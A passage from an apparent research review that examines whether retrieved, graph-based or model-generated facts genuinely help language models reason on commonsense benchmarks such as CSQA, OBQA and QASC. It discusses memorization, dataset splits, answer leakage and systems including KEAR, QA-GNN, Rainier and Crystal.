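2. The unaided model chooses a wrong option, such as "erosion prevention".
3. Researchers add the facts that differential heating of air produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity.
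4. The same model now chooses "electricity production".
5. The model must therefore have combined the two facts.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the facts is more informative than a single score because the question and options stay the same. However, the comparison only applies to questions that the model gets wrong without the facts and right with them. BERT-Large answered more than 60% of QASC's earlier four-option questions correctly without retrieved sentences, so most of its correct answers with retrieval were probably to questions it could already answer.

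A model that fails a question without being given a fact may also have learned that fact already. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small language models on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD. Giving the models passages from their own training data that contained the answers multiplied accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.4 on average for the smallest models and by 1.9 for the largest. On SQuAD, it multiplied accuracy by 4.4 and 2.6. The passages must have helped the models to use or recall information they had already seen in training.

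The larger models in *NanoKnow* also answered more questions without help. As unaided models improve, there are fewer errors for added facts to correct, so the argument applies to fewer questions.

The model tested with facts may also differ from the one tested without them. When researchers fine-tune, they usually train one copy with facts and another without, so the two end up with different weights. A system such as HGN also has extra trainable parts for processing the graph. Some of the gain could come from those parts rather than from the facts, which researchers can check by supplying irrelevant facts.

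The conclusion that the model combined the facts is the hardest step to justify. One added fact may be enough to give the answer, as with some of OBQA's second facts, or its words may make the right option look more familiar.

A small gain is also ambiguous. Mihaylov and colleagues' network still scored below people when it was given both facts for each OBQA question, and they took this as a sign that combining the facts required non-trivial reasoning. BERT-Large later did well with both facts, which suggests that much of the gap was due to the weakness of the earlier network.

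Bian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Enhanced Commonsense Question Answering via Knowledge-to-Text Transformation*, found a large gap between current models and their own models given "golden" knowledge. They concluded that question answering models were far from making full use of outside knowledge. That conclusion holds only to the extent that the golden knowledge informs the model without giving away the answer.

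### Three kinds of memorization

Researchers often contrast reasoning with memorization, but the word can refer to at least three different things.

| What the model remembers | Example |
|---|---|
| A test item | The heating question appeared in its training data along with the answer "electricity production" |
| A general fact | Wind is used for producing electricity |
| A word association | "People" often goes with "populated areas" |

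Remembering a test item makes the test invalid as a measure of reasoning, but remembering a general fact doesn't, since people also reason with facts they remember. A word association can reflect real knowledge, but a model can use it without checking whether it fits the question.

The three benchmark papers are concerned with different kinds of memorization. Mihaylov and colleagues wrote that the goal of an open-book exam is "not to evaluate memorization", by which they meant remembering the facts in the book. Talmor and colleagues were concerned about models learning to associate a concept with an answer. Khot and colleagues wanted to prevent models from reusing what they had learned from very similar training questions, which is close to remembering a test item.

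In the five-step argument, the fact that the question doesn't state the answer rules out copying from the question, but it doesn't rule out any of the three kinds of memorization. The unaided model's failure is evidence against all three, because it shows that the model couldn't recall the item, retrieve the general fact or find a helpful association from the question and options alone.

Adding facts could help a model in three ways. A sentence about wind could help the model recall a test item, or a general fact that it failed to recall before. It could also introduce a word that is strongly associated with the right option. If "wind" alone makes the model more likely to choose "electricity production", the model doesn't need the fact that differential heating produces wind.

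### How the questions are split

Benchmark makers can limit some kinds of memorization by controlling which questions go into the training and test sets. Khot and colleagues wanted QASC questions written from the same or similar seed facts to be in the same set, so they measured how many informative words each pair of seed facts shared and then ran an optimization program. They had the program ignore pairs with low similarity so that it would finish within an hour. The training set uses 722 seed facts, and the development and test sets use 103 each.

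This rule applies only to seed facts. Workers chose the second fact freely from 17 million sentences, and Khot and colleagues describe no rule to prevent the same second fact from being used in both training and test questions. A model could therefore learn a second fact in training and need it in the test. They also don't report scores for a random split, so how much their rule reduces memorization is unknown.

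The CSQA paper compares two splits, and BERT-Large scored almost eight points lower on the random split. Talmor and colleagues attribute this to models memorizing a link between a concept and an answer, then being misled when the concept appears in another question with a different answer.

The way the questions were made could produce this problem. In the three river questions described earlier, each answer is a distractor in the other two. A model that learns from the waterfall question to connect "river" with "waterfall" may then choose "waterfall" in the bridge question. If all three questions passed the quality check and 80% of questions go to training at random, a test question has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two companions in the training set.

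Other scores in the paper, averaged in the table, help to test this explanation. The untrained methods never learned from CSQA questions. One, for example, picks the option whose words are most similar to the question.

| Methods | Distractors | Random split | Concepts kept apart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four untrained methods | Original | 25.7% | 25.6% | −0.1 |
| Ten models trained on CSQA | Original | 33.7% | 39.3% | +5.6 |
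| Ten models trained on CSQA | Random concepts | 75.9% | 76.7% | +0.8 |

All ten trained models scored 1.1 to 10.0 points higher when the concepts were kept apart. The untrained methods did about equally well on both splits, which suggests that the difference comes from training and not from easier test questions. This evidence is limited because the untrained methods barely beat guessing, and their scores might not reflect a difference in difficulty.

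The difference almost disappears with random distractors. This also fits the explanation, since "waterfall" is then unlikely to be an option in the bridge question, so the learned link can't mislead the model. However, models trained with random distractors can usually answer correctly by picking the only option related to the question, so they may never learn such links.

A more direct test would count how often a model's wrong choice was the right answer to a companion question in the training set. Talmor and colleagues don't report this count. Their explanation is plausible and fits the available scores, but is unconfirmed.

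Even if this is correct, the random split only penalizes crude memorization. A model that had memorized the training questions exactly could benefit from the split. In the bridge question, it could rule out "waterfall" and "valley" because they were the answers to the other two river questions, and choose among three options instead of five. The lower scores suggest that the models of 2018 did not do this much, but they don't show that a larger model couldn't.

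### What counts as reasoning

Mihaylov and colleagues define reasoning on OBQA as the ability to combine a fact from the book with common knowledge. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it more strictly, as a search through intermediate concepts until it connects the concepts in the input to those in the output. In the heating question, "wind" would be the intermediate concept.

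They distinguish reasoning from memorization, which is the near-exact reproduction of text seen before, and from "comprehension", which relies on learned associations that still work when the wording changes. Their example of comprehension is the CSQA question about where Sammy might go to find people. The association between "people" and "populated areas" can be enough to choose the right answer without a search.

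One easy question doesn't show that association is enough for the whole benchmark, and Cui and colleagues found that simple word counts predict its answers poorly. But modern language models learn much richer associations than these counts, so a correct answer could still be comprehension in this sense.

The definition also requires each step of a search, and the decision to stop, to depend on what the previous steps found. These benchmarks fit that requirement less well. A QASC question is meant to need exactly two facts, so a program could always look up two facts and then stop. Nwadike and colleagues would not count such a fixed procedure as search. They also argue that a network such as BERT, which scores each option in a single pass, can carry out a fixed series of steps but can't keep searching for as long as a question requires.

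A model could therefore reason on QASC in Mihaylov and colleagues' weaker sense but not in this stronger one. The weaker sense is more useful for judging what added facts do, since the questions were written to need only one or a few facts. A claim that a gain shows a general ability to reason would have to use the stronger sense and be tested on questions that require different numbers of steps.

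Nwadike and colleagues also rank the evidence for reasoning. Accuracy alone ranks lowest, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. Showing the model's intermediate steps is stronger evidence, and checking that each step is valid is stronger still. They recommend changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. For the heating question, researchers could replace the fact about electricity with "Wind is used for drying grain" and add "drying grain" as an option. A model that combines the facts should switch to that option.

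A gain on CSQA, OBQA or QASC supports a claim of reasoning only if the model uses the content of the added facts, the facts do not simply name the answer, and the test questions are new to the model. Replacing a fact would test the first condition.

Nwadike and colleagues describe two ways this last condition can fail. If a model has seen the test questions, it may remember the answers. If it has only seen many similar questions, it may have learned a pattern that makes reasoning unnecessary. In their example, a model that has seen three school math problems may have to reason to solve the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern.

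One concern is that test questions may end up in pretraining data, but fine-tuning on thousands of CSQA questions could have a similar effect, even if every test question is new to the model.

In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, including some of CSQA's makers, later raised a similar concern about benchmarks in general. They wrote that language models exploit flaws in benchmarks to match human scores, yet still make errors that show a lack of common sense. They collected their new dataset of 14,343 yes/no questions through a game in which players earned points by writing questions that misled an AI opponent.

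## How do models use facts retrieved from text or a knowledge graph?

Most systems that retrieve facts pass them to a language model in one of two ways. Some write the facts as text beside the question, as KEAR (2021) does. Others keep them as a graph and process it with a second network, as QA-GNN (2021) does. Much stronger language models now exist, but researchers were still comparing new graph systems with QA-GNN in 2026.

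The CSQA question "What is a treat that your dog will enjoy?" can illustrate both designs. Its options are salad, petted, affection, bone and lots of attention.

### Facts as text: KEAR

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, describe KEAR, a Microsoft system that collects text from three sources. For the option "bone", it works as follows:

1. Write the question, followed by the option.
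2. Look for a ConceptNet triple that links the question concept, "dog", to the option. ConceptNet has one, which says that dogs desire bones.
3. Look up "dog" and "bone" in Wiktionary, an online dictionary, and take the first definition of each.
4. Search a collection of training questions for the ten most similar ones, and add them with their correct answers. One of them is "What do dogs like to eat?", with the answer "bones".
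5. Join all this text with separators and give it to a fine-tuned language model, which scores the option.

KEAR does the same for the other four options, then chooses the highest-scoring of the five. The language model needs no new parts because it processes the facts the same way it processes the question.

If ConceptNet has no direct link between the question concept and an option, KEAR takes a triple that starts with the option instead. It gives each candidate triple the score

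c × N / Nᵣ

where c is ConceptNet's confidence in the triple, N is the number of triples that start with the option, and Nᵣ is the number of those that use the same relation. Suppose 12 triples start with "salad", and six of them use AtLocation but only one uses MadeOf. At equal confidence, the MadeOf triple scores 12 and each AtLocation triple scores 2, so KEAR prefers the rarer relation.

### What the three sources contribute

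Without the added text, DeBERTa, a later language model related to BERT, got the dog question wrong, while KEAR correctly chose "bone". Xu and colleagues argue that all three sources were critical, but the example doesn't support this. The definitions describe a dog as a domesticated mammal and bone as skeletal material, and neither mentions treats. The similar training question comes much closer to giving the answer.

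The ConceptNet triples rule out only salad, because the graph links dogs to petting, affection, bones and lots of attention as things they desire, but has no such link for salad. Salad is therefore almost certainly the distractor that a worker made up. In the paper's other example, which asks what has a surface with many sides, ConceptNet links "surface" to every option except "triangle". Xu and colleagues explain that dogs do not desire salad and that a triangle has no surface, but a model could also learn that the option without a link is usually wrong. Tel-Aviv University warns about this advantage on its leaderboard.

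The table shows how much each source added on the 1,221 CSQA development questions. Each score is the best of three training runs.

| Added text | ELECTRA-large | DeBERTa-xxlarge | DeBERTaV3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ConceptNet triple | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Dictionary definitions | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Similar training questions | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
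| All three | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

DeBERTaV3-large got 15.4% of the questions wrong without added text. Ruling out the worker's distractor could therefore account for the whole 2.1-point gain from ConceptNet, as with Ma and colleagues' network.

Retrieving similar training questions helped this model most, though they add little knowledge from outside CSQA. Searching only CSQA's own training questions gave 87.0%, almost the same as the 87.1% in the table for the full collection, which includes questions from 17 datasets. The unaided model had already been trained on the CSQA questions. Retrieval may have supplied details it had not retained, which is why Xu and colleagues use them.

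Retrieved training questions could also help in a less useful way. For the river question whose answer is "bridge", KEAR might retrieve the companion question whose answer is "waterfall", and a model could learn to rule out "waterfall". The paper does not test for this.

### KEAR's score and the human score

On the official CSQA test, a single KEAR model scored 86.1%, and an ensemble of 39 models scored 89.4%. Humans scored 88.9%, about six fewer correct answers than the ensemble out of 1,140 questions. Xu and colleagues call this human parity, but the lead is far smaller than the uncertainty in the human score.

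A single KEAR model scored 91.2% on the development set but 86.1% on the test set. The team had used the development set to choose the settings, the best run and the 39 ensemble members from 48 trained models, which tends to inflate scores on it. The paper gives no official test score for DeBERTa without the added text, so the size of KEAR's gain on the test set is unknown.

### Facts as a graph: QA-GNN

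Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, keep the retrieved facts in graph form. Their system combines RoBERTa with a graph neural network, which represents each concept as a vector and updates it using the vectors of linked concepts. For the dog question and the option "bone", it would work like this:

1. Find the ConceptNet concepts in the text, such as "treat", "dog", "enjoy" and "bone".
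2. Extract these concepts and any others that lie on a path of up to two links between them. The result, called a subgraph, would include the link from "dog" to "bone".
3. Add a node for the text itself, which starts with RoBERTa's vector for the question and option, and connect it to the concepts from step 1.
4. Score how relevant each concept is to the text, and keep the 200 most relevant.
5. Update all the vectors in five rounds.
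6. Score the option using RoBERTa's original vector, the final vector of the text node and a summary of the concept vectors.

The relevance score in step 4 addresses the problem that a subgraph can contain many unrelated concepts. For a concept v, it is

ρᵥ = P(name of v | question and option)

The system puts the concept's name next to the text and uses RoBERTa to estimate how probable the name is there. "Meat" and "fossil" might both be linked to "bone", but "meat" should score higher in a question about treats.

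In each round, the network then updates the vector hₜ of every node t:

hₜ′ = f(Σₛ αₛₜ mₛₜ) + hₜ

Here s stands for each node linked to t, and for t itself. The message mₛₜ depends on the vector of s and the type of link, so a "desires" link can have a different effect from an "is located at" link. The weight αₛₜ, which depends partly on the relevance scores, controls how much the message counts. The function f is a small trained network.

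A simplified example uses single numbers instead of vectors and lets f leave its input unchanged. Suppose "bone" starts at 0.2. It receives a message of 0.9 from "dog" with a weight of 0.5, a message of 0.1 from "fossil" with a weight of 0.1, and its own message of 0.2 with a weight of 0.3. Its new value is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.72

Most of the change comes from "dog". After one round, a node has information only from its direct neighbors, and each further round adds information from one link further away. Five rounds are enough for information to leave the text node, travel along three links in ConceptNet and return to it.

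### How much the graph added

On the in-house CSQA test of 1,241 questions taken from the training set, RoBERTa-large scored 68.7% alone and 73.4% with QA-GNN. These scores are averages, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, but the results tables don't give the number of runs. On the official test, QA-GNN scored 76.1%, compared with 72.1% for a RoBERTa model on the leaderboard.

QA-GNN also raised RoBERTa-large's OBQA test score from 64.8% to 67.8%, but the scores varied by more than two points between runs. It raised AristoRoBERTa's score more, from 78.4% to 82.8%. AristoRoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa that also takes retrieved science sentences as input, so this gain, like HGN's, is what ConceptNet adds to retrieved text.

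Access to ConceptNet did not always improve a model's score. When Yasunaga and colleagues combined AristoRoBERTa with each of three older graph networks that used ConceptNet, its OBQA score fell by three to seven points.

The links between the text node and the graph appear to matter most in QA-GNN. Removing them lowered accuracy on the CSQA development set from 76.5% to 74.8%, while removing the relevance scores lowered it to 75.6%. The scores helped more on questions with more than ten concepts, where the subgraph is larger and likely to contain more irrelevant material.

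Yasunaga and colleagues also argue that QA-GNN handles negation better. One CSQA question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. RoBERTa chose "hair brush" with or without the "not", while QA-GNN correctly switched from "art supply" to "hair brush" when the "not" was removed. But it failed on a question with a double negative. On all in-house test questions containing negation words, QA-GNN raised accuracy by 4.6 points, about the same as its overall gain of 4.7, so it helped no more with these questions than with others.

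### Graph models before and after QA-GNN

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the in-house split and a model, also called KagNet, that looks for paths of up to three links between the concepts in a question and an option. The model discards unlikely paths, reads each remaining path in order, and gives more weight to the paths that seem most useful. With BERT-Large, it raised the official CSQA test score from 56.7% to 58.9%. The team trained at least three versions and chose the one that scored best on the development set.

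Lin and colleagues found that KagNet struggled with negation and with questions that have several plausible answers. One question asks what traveling from new place to new place is likely to be. The official answer is "exhilarating", but "exhausting" is also an option, and the choice may depend more on the traveler than on common sense.

MHGRN, the model from *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, combines paths like KagNet's with a graph neural network. QA-GNN then added the text node and relevance scores, but RoBERTa still finishes processing the text before the graph network starts, so the graph can't affect how RoBERTa interprets the words. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the two networks exchange information in several layers, through one extra token in the text and one extra node in the graph.

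The table compares the four systems on the in-house CSQA test, all with RoBERTa-large.

| System | Accuracy | Gain over RoBERTa-large alone (68.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| KagNet | 69.0% | 0.3 points |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 2.4 points |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 4.7 points |
| GreaseLM | 74.2% | 5.5 points |

The scores are averages over an unstated number of runs, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.9, so QA-GNN's lead over MHGRN is clearer than GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN. On OBQA, GreaseLM raised AristoRoBERTa's score from 78.4% to 84.8%.

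The improvements may not come from better reasoning over the graph, since *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) found that a very simple counting network could outperform existing graph modules on both benchmarks.

### Which knowledge sources help which datasets

The source of the facts also matters. *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) sorts sources by their relation to a dataset. Its experiments did not include CSQA, OBQA or QASC, but the same distinctions apply to these benchmarks.

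| Relation to the dataset | Dataset and source | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Directly derived | aNLI and the stories it came from | What probably happened between two events |
| Partially derived | SocialIQA and ATOMIC | How people act and feel in social situations |
| Relevant | PIQA and WikiHow | How to do practical tasks |

In the second row, people used events from ATOMIC to write new questions, so the source doesn't simply contain the answers. People used ConceptNet in a similar way to write the questions in CSQA. The questions in OBQA and QASC came from science facts instead, so ConceptNet is relevant to them but isn't the source they were written from.

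Mitra and colleagues compared several sources for aNLI, using RoBERTa and the 1,532 validation questions. RoBERTa scored 86.7% with the stories behind the dataset and 85.0% with a collection of other commonsense texts. To reduce the advantage of a shared source, they also tested it with only the story sentences retrieved for the training questions, and it scored 85.8%.

They also compared ways of using the facts. One was to train BERT further on the whole source, and another was to retrieve ten sentences for each answer option. On PIQA, BERT scored 74.5% with further training alone. Adding retrieval raised the score to 76.8% when the system learned how much weight to give each sentence, but lowered it to 67.7% when the system joined the ten sentences into one passage. Both versions used the same source and retrieval method, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are useless.

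Accuracy rose with the number of retrieved sentences on SocialIQA and PIQA but fell on aNLI. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences acted as noise on aNLI, where the most relevant sentences come directly from the source stories.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Some recent graph systems still use RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019. *VisKG-LM* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes out the ConceptNet paths for each question and option, turns the text into an image, and encodes the image once in advance. RoBERTa-large processes the question and option first and uses the stored encoding only in its last layer. This design avoids processing the same graph again in every training run.

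VisKG-LM averaged 75.2% on the in-house CSQA test over nine runs, 6.5 points above the 68.7% usually reported for RoBERTa-large alone. Peng and colleagues list the 68.7% among earlier results. In their main comparison, they gave RoBERTa-large the same ConceptNet paths in the form of plain text.

| Input to RoBERTa-large | CSQA in-house test | OBQA test |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet paths as text | 71.0% | 79.1% |
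| ConceptNet paths as stored images | 75.2% | 85.6% |

The paths are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from how the model receives and processes them. VisKG-LM also uses about 47 million more parameters when it answers, which may contribute to its lead.

VisKG-LM's gain on OBQA is less clear because the comparison has no score for the same model without facts. The only score without ConceptNet, 78.4%, belongs to AristoRoBERTa, which reads science sentences. Yasunaga and colleagues had measured plain RoBERTa-large, the model that VisKG-LM uses, at 64.8%. Against that baseline, adding ConceptNet paths as text would have raised the score by about 14 points, far more than the three points QA-GNN added, but differences in how the two teams trained RoBERTa-large could explain part of the increase.

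Other systems put graph facts into prompts for larger language models. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tests one such system, KnowGPT, on CSQA and OBQA using ConceptNet. It compares KnowGPT with fine-tuned models, with general models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without graph facts, and with other ways of putting a graph into a prompt. Only a comparison between KnowGPT and the same general model without graph facts measures how much those facts add.

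In Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on QASC, described earlier, text retrieval raised the models' scores from below 50% to at least 60%. These gains are much larger than those of the graph systems on CSQA, but the unaided models were also weaker, and QASC's text collection contains the facts behind each question.

### Does the gain shrink as the unaided model improves?

It often does, but not always. The fairest test is to use the same method on the same questions with a weaker and a stronger language model. The next table shows this comparison for the systems described above. KagNet's and KEAR's scores are for the CSQA development set, and the others are test scores.

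| Method and benchmark | Weaker model alone | Gain in points | Stronger model alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KagNet on CSQA | BERT-Large, 62.3% | 2.1 | RoBERTa, 77.5% | 0.1 |
| Mitra and colleagues on aNLI | BERT, 66.8% | 8.2 | RoBERTa, 83.9% | 0.3 |
| Mitra and colleagues on PIQA | BERT, 69.2% | 3.1 | RoBERTa, 79.4% | −1.2 |
| Mitra and colleagues on SocialIQA | BERT, 64.5% | 2.7 | RoBERTa, 76.7% | 1.3 |
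| KEAR on CSQA, all sources | ELECTRA-large, 82.1% | 6.6 | DeBERTaV3-large, 84.6% | 6.6 |
| QA-GNN on OBQA | RoBERTa-large, 64.8% | 3.0 | AristoRoBERTa, 78.4% | 4.4 |

In the first four rows, most or much of the gain disappears with the stronger model. KagNet's gain with RoBERTa is about one question out of 1,221. Lin and colleagues also noted that in August 2019, plain RoBERTa scored higher on the official CSQA test than every system that extended it, and was the best model overall. On PIQA, the retrieved sentences lowered RoBERTa's score, and Mitra and colleagues concluded that they distracted it from more useful knowledge it had learned in pretraining.

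The last two rows are weaker evidence against this pattern. KEAR's two language models differ by only 2.5 points without added text, so a trend would be hard to see. KEAR's gain from ConceptNet alone did fall, from 3.1 points to 2.1. On OBQA, AristoRoBERTa's advantage comes partly from retrieved science sentences, so it is not just a stronger unaided model. QA-GNN's results on OBQA also varied too much between runs to show that the gain grew.

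A clearer exception is a set of questions that Mitra and colleagues generated about the parents, grandparents and siblings of people in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Retrieved facts raised BERT's test score from 77.0% to 91.2% and RoBERTa's from 78.4% to 93.4%. Both models' pretraining data probably included many of these family relationships, but neither model could recall them reliably. Without the retrieved facts, RoBERTa scored only slightly higher than BERT, so the facts were about equally useful to both.

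This suggests that the gain depends more on whether a model has already learned the missing facts than on its general ability. Stronger models have probably learned that dogs enjoy bones, but may not have learned a more obscure fact about biology or someone's family. Retrieval could therefore still help with some QASC questions after it has stopped helping with most of CSQA.

Replacing the language model can also improve accuracy more than adding facts. In Xu and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large scored 76.7% on the CSQA development set without retrieval, while DeBERTaV3-large, which is only about 18% larger, scored 84.6%. That 7.9-point difference exceeds the gain from any of the graph systems above on CSQA.

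The same unaided model's score can vary between papers by as much as a reported gain. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on these development questions is 73.1% in the QA-GNN paper, 76.7% in the KEAR paper and 77.5% in the KagNet paper. QA-GNN scored 76.5% on them with ConceptNet, below two of the three scores for RoBERTa-large without it. The QA-GNN paper used the in-house split, which left about 13% fewer training questions, and reported an average, whereas the KEAR paper reported its best run. QA-GNN's four-point lead over RoBERTa on the official test suggests that its gain is not just due to a weak baseline. However, that comparison uses another team's RoBERTa model, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the graph.

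## How do models use knowledge that a language model writes?

Having a language model write facts is useful when no graph or text collection covers the question. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, used one model to write statements and another to answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Give GPT-3 an instruction and five sample questions, each with a helpful statement, followed by the new question without its options.
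2. Have GPT-3 write 20 statements, and discard blanks and repeats.
3. Put one statement in front of the question and have the answering model give each option a probability. Repeat this for every statement, and once with no statement.
4. Choose the option with the highest probability in any of these runs.

One CSQA question is "Where does a heifer's master live?" Without added knowledge, the answering model gave "slaughter house" a probability of 0.89 and the right answer, "farm house", only 0.01. GPT-3 wrote that the master of a heifer is a farmer, and with this statement the model gave "farm house" 0.92. The system picks the answer that gets the highest probability in either case, so it answered "farm house".

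The method relies on confidence alone, so a false statement can determine the answer if it makes the answering model highly confident. Even so, choosing the most confident run was more accurate on QASC (58.3%) than adding up each option's probabilities across all runs (56.3%). Accuracy was highest with about 20 statements and fell when GPT-3 wrote more, perhaps because the extra ones were less reliable.

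### Statements, answers and random sentences

A gain from this method could have causes other than useful knowledge. GPT-3 may work out the answer and put it in the statement, so that the answering model only has to copy it (answer-passing). The system also runs the answering model up to 21 times instead of once, and the extra computation might help regardless of what the statements contain.

Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities by replacing the statements with other text from GPT-3. The table shows development set scores for T5 without fine-tuning and for UnifiedQA fine-tuned on each benchmark. Both models have 11 billion parameters.

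| Text added to the question | CSQA, T5 | CSQA, UnifiedQA | QASC, T5 | QASC, UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 85.2% | 48.2% | 81.8% |
| Random sentences | 21.8% | 85.4% | 49.4% | 82.2% |
| Continuations of the question | 42.5% | 85.3% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3's answers | 51.8% | 84.9% | 52.5% | 81.5% |
| Generated statements | 47.3% | 85.3% | 58.3% | 84.0% |
| QASC's gold facts | – | – | 76.9% | 90.1% |

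On CSQA, the generated statements helped T5, but they raised the number of correct answers by the fine-tuned model, UnifiedQA, by only two out of 1,221. Random sentences raised it by three. On QASC, the statements helped both models, and the gains held on the official test, where T5 rose from 44.9% to 55.0% and UnifiedQA from 76.7% to 80.3%.

Extra computation explains little of the QASC gain, since random sentences require as many runs of the model as generated statements do and added about a point or less. For T5, it is harder to rule out that the statements help by passing on GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 scored 71.6% on CSQA and 66.1% on QASC when it answered the questions itself, far above unaided T5, so T5 could improve just by copying those answers. On CSQA, GPT-3's answers helped T5 more than its statements did.

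The best evidence that GPT-3's knowledge statements do more than pass on its answers comes from UnifiedQA on QASC. UnifiedQA was already much better than GPT-3 at these questions. Adding GPT-3's answers slightly lowered UnifiedQA's score, whereas adding the statements raised it.

GPT-3 can also benefit from statements it wrote itself. They raised its accuracy by 9 points on NumerSense, a test of everyday number facts. No stronger model supplied the answers, although GPT-3's statements could still have contained them.

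Liu and colleagues tried to discourage statements that give away the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins have, their sample statement explains that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird. They considered "Penguins have two wings" a poor sample because it answers the question directly. But two of their five CSQA samples contain the right answer. In one, the question asks what Google Maps has replaced, the answer is "atlas", and the statement mentions a "paper atlas".

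In the four CSQA successes that the paper prints, the statements also nearly name the answer. They contain "farmer" (for "farm house"), "happier" (for "happiness"), "rich" (for "rich person") and "attention" (for "lots of attention"). These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Two experts rated statements that had changed T5's answer on NumerSense or QASC, without knowing whether the change was for the better. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct and 72% helpful. Among statements that had corrected an answer, they judged 93% helpful. But they were instructed to count a statement as helpful even if it gave the answer directly, so the ratings don't show whether the helpful statements supplied useful knowledge or just the answer.

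### Rainier: rewarding helpful statements

In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) trained T5-large, a much smaller model than GPT-3, to write statements that help an answering model. GPT-3 had no such training. They first trained T5-large to imitate the statements GPT-3 wrote for training questions from eight benchmarks, including CSQA, OBQA and QASC. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They kept the answering model, UnifiedQA-large, fixed.

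The reward depends on the answering model's margin, which is its score for the right option minus its highest score for a wrong one. A positive margin means a correct answer. For each statement, the reward is

r = ½ × [tanh(margin with the statement) − tanh(margin without it)]

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a statement changes the margin from −1 to 1.5, which corrects a wrong answer, the reward is ½ × (0.91 + 0.76), or about 0.83. The opposite change would give a reward of −0.83. Raising the margin from 2 to 3 gives only 0.02, because the answer was already right. To keep the statements fluent, the team also subtracted a penalty when Rainier's writing moved too far from what it had learned by imitation.

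On the official test sets, Rainier's statements raised UnifiedQA-large's score from 53.0% to 60.2% on CSQA and from 45.7% to 54.1% on QASC. On OBQA, the score fell from 70.2% to 69.6%, a difference of three questions if the test set had 500. Liu and colleagues suggest that OBQA showed no gain because UnifiedQA had already been trained on it.

The same observation suggests another explanation for the gains on CSQA and QASC. Rainier had trained on thousands of questions from those benchmarks and UnifiedQA had not, so the pair benefited from training data that UnifiedQA alone lacked. The later Crystal paper reports results for a T5-large model fine-tuned to answer the same training questions directly. It scored 67.4% on CSQA's development set and 54.8% on QASC's, while UnifiedQA with Rainier scored 67.2% and 55.0%. Training a model to write statements was thus about as useful as training one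 of the same size to answer the questions.

On four benchmarks that neither Rainier nor UnifiedQA-large had trained on, Rainier's statements raised average development accuracy from 39.6% to 41.5%. They also helped other answering models, including one four times Rainier's size, so Rainier had not merely learned what works for UnifiedQA-large. These results don't rule out that the statements give away the answer, because a statement that names the right option would help almost any model.

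For example, one QASC question asks what a reptile descended from pelycosaurs was ancestral to. Rainier wrote, "Reptiles are the ancestors of all mammals," and UnifiedQA changed its answer to "mammals". Rainier's input included the answer options, while GPT-3's input in the earlier method did not, so Rainier could pick an option and write a sentence based on it.

Three experts judged 64% of Rainier's statements correct and 25% incorrect, and rated 58% helpful and 24% harmful. In their sample, 420 statements had changed a wrong answer to a right one and 246 had done the reverse, so the net gain in accuracy reflects many changes in both directions.

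### Crystal: writing and answering with one model

*Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) trains a single T5 model to write knowledge statements and to answer questions with them. The model first learns to imitate GPT-3's statements and to answer questions with their help. Training then alternates between writing statements, using the same reward formula as Rainier but with the model's own answers, and answering questions with the statements it has written.

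The next table compares Crystal with T5 models fine-tuned to answer the same training questions directly. All scores are for development sets.

| Model size | CSQA | OBQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, direct | 67.4% | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| 770 million, Crystal | 70.5% | 64.2% | 56.8% |
| 3 billion, direct | 77.0% | 72.0% | 67.8% |
| 3 billion, Crystal | 80.1% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| 11 billion, direct | 82.0% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
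| 11 billion, Crystal | 82.3% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

This comparison is fairer than Rainier's because both models learned from the same questions. Crystal scored higher in all nine cases, though by only four questions on CSQA at the largest size. On OBQA and QASC, the 11-billion-parameter model still gained 5.4 and 3.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that extra facts keep helping at larger model sizes when the model has not learned them.

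Crystal still has two advantages over the direct model besides its own knowledge. It learned from GPT-3's statements, and it combines the answers it gets from several statements, while the direct model answers once. Removing the reinforcement learning stage, which uses the reward, lowered average accuracy across ten datasets by only 0.5 to 0.6 points, while Crystal's full lead over the direct models was 1.7 to 2.5 points.

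Liu and colleagues did not train Crystal to answer without a statement, because it might then learn to ignore the statements. When they added such training to the first stage of the smallest model, its average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

They also had three experts compare 100 statements with the answers Crystal gave. Unlike the earlier ratings, these distinguish support from mere restatement:

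| Relation of the statement to Crystal's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Supports it as part of a real chain of reasoning | 34% |
| Only restates the question and the answer | 19% |
| On the same topic, but neither supports nor refutes any option | 31% |
| Repeats information from the question | 5% |
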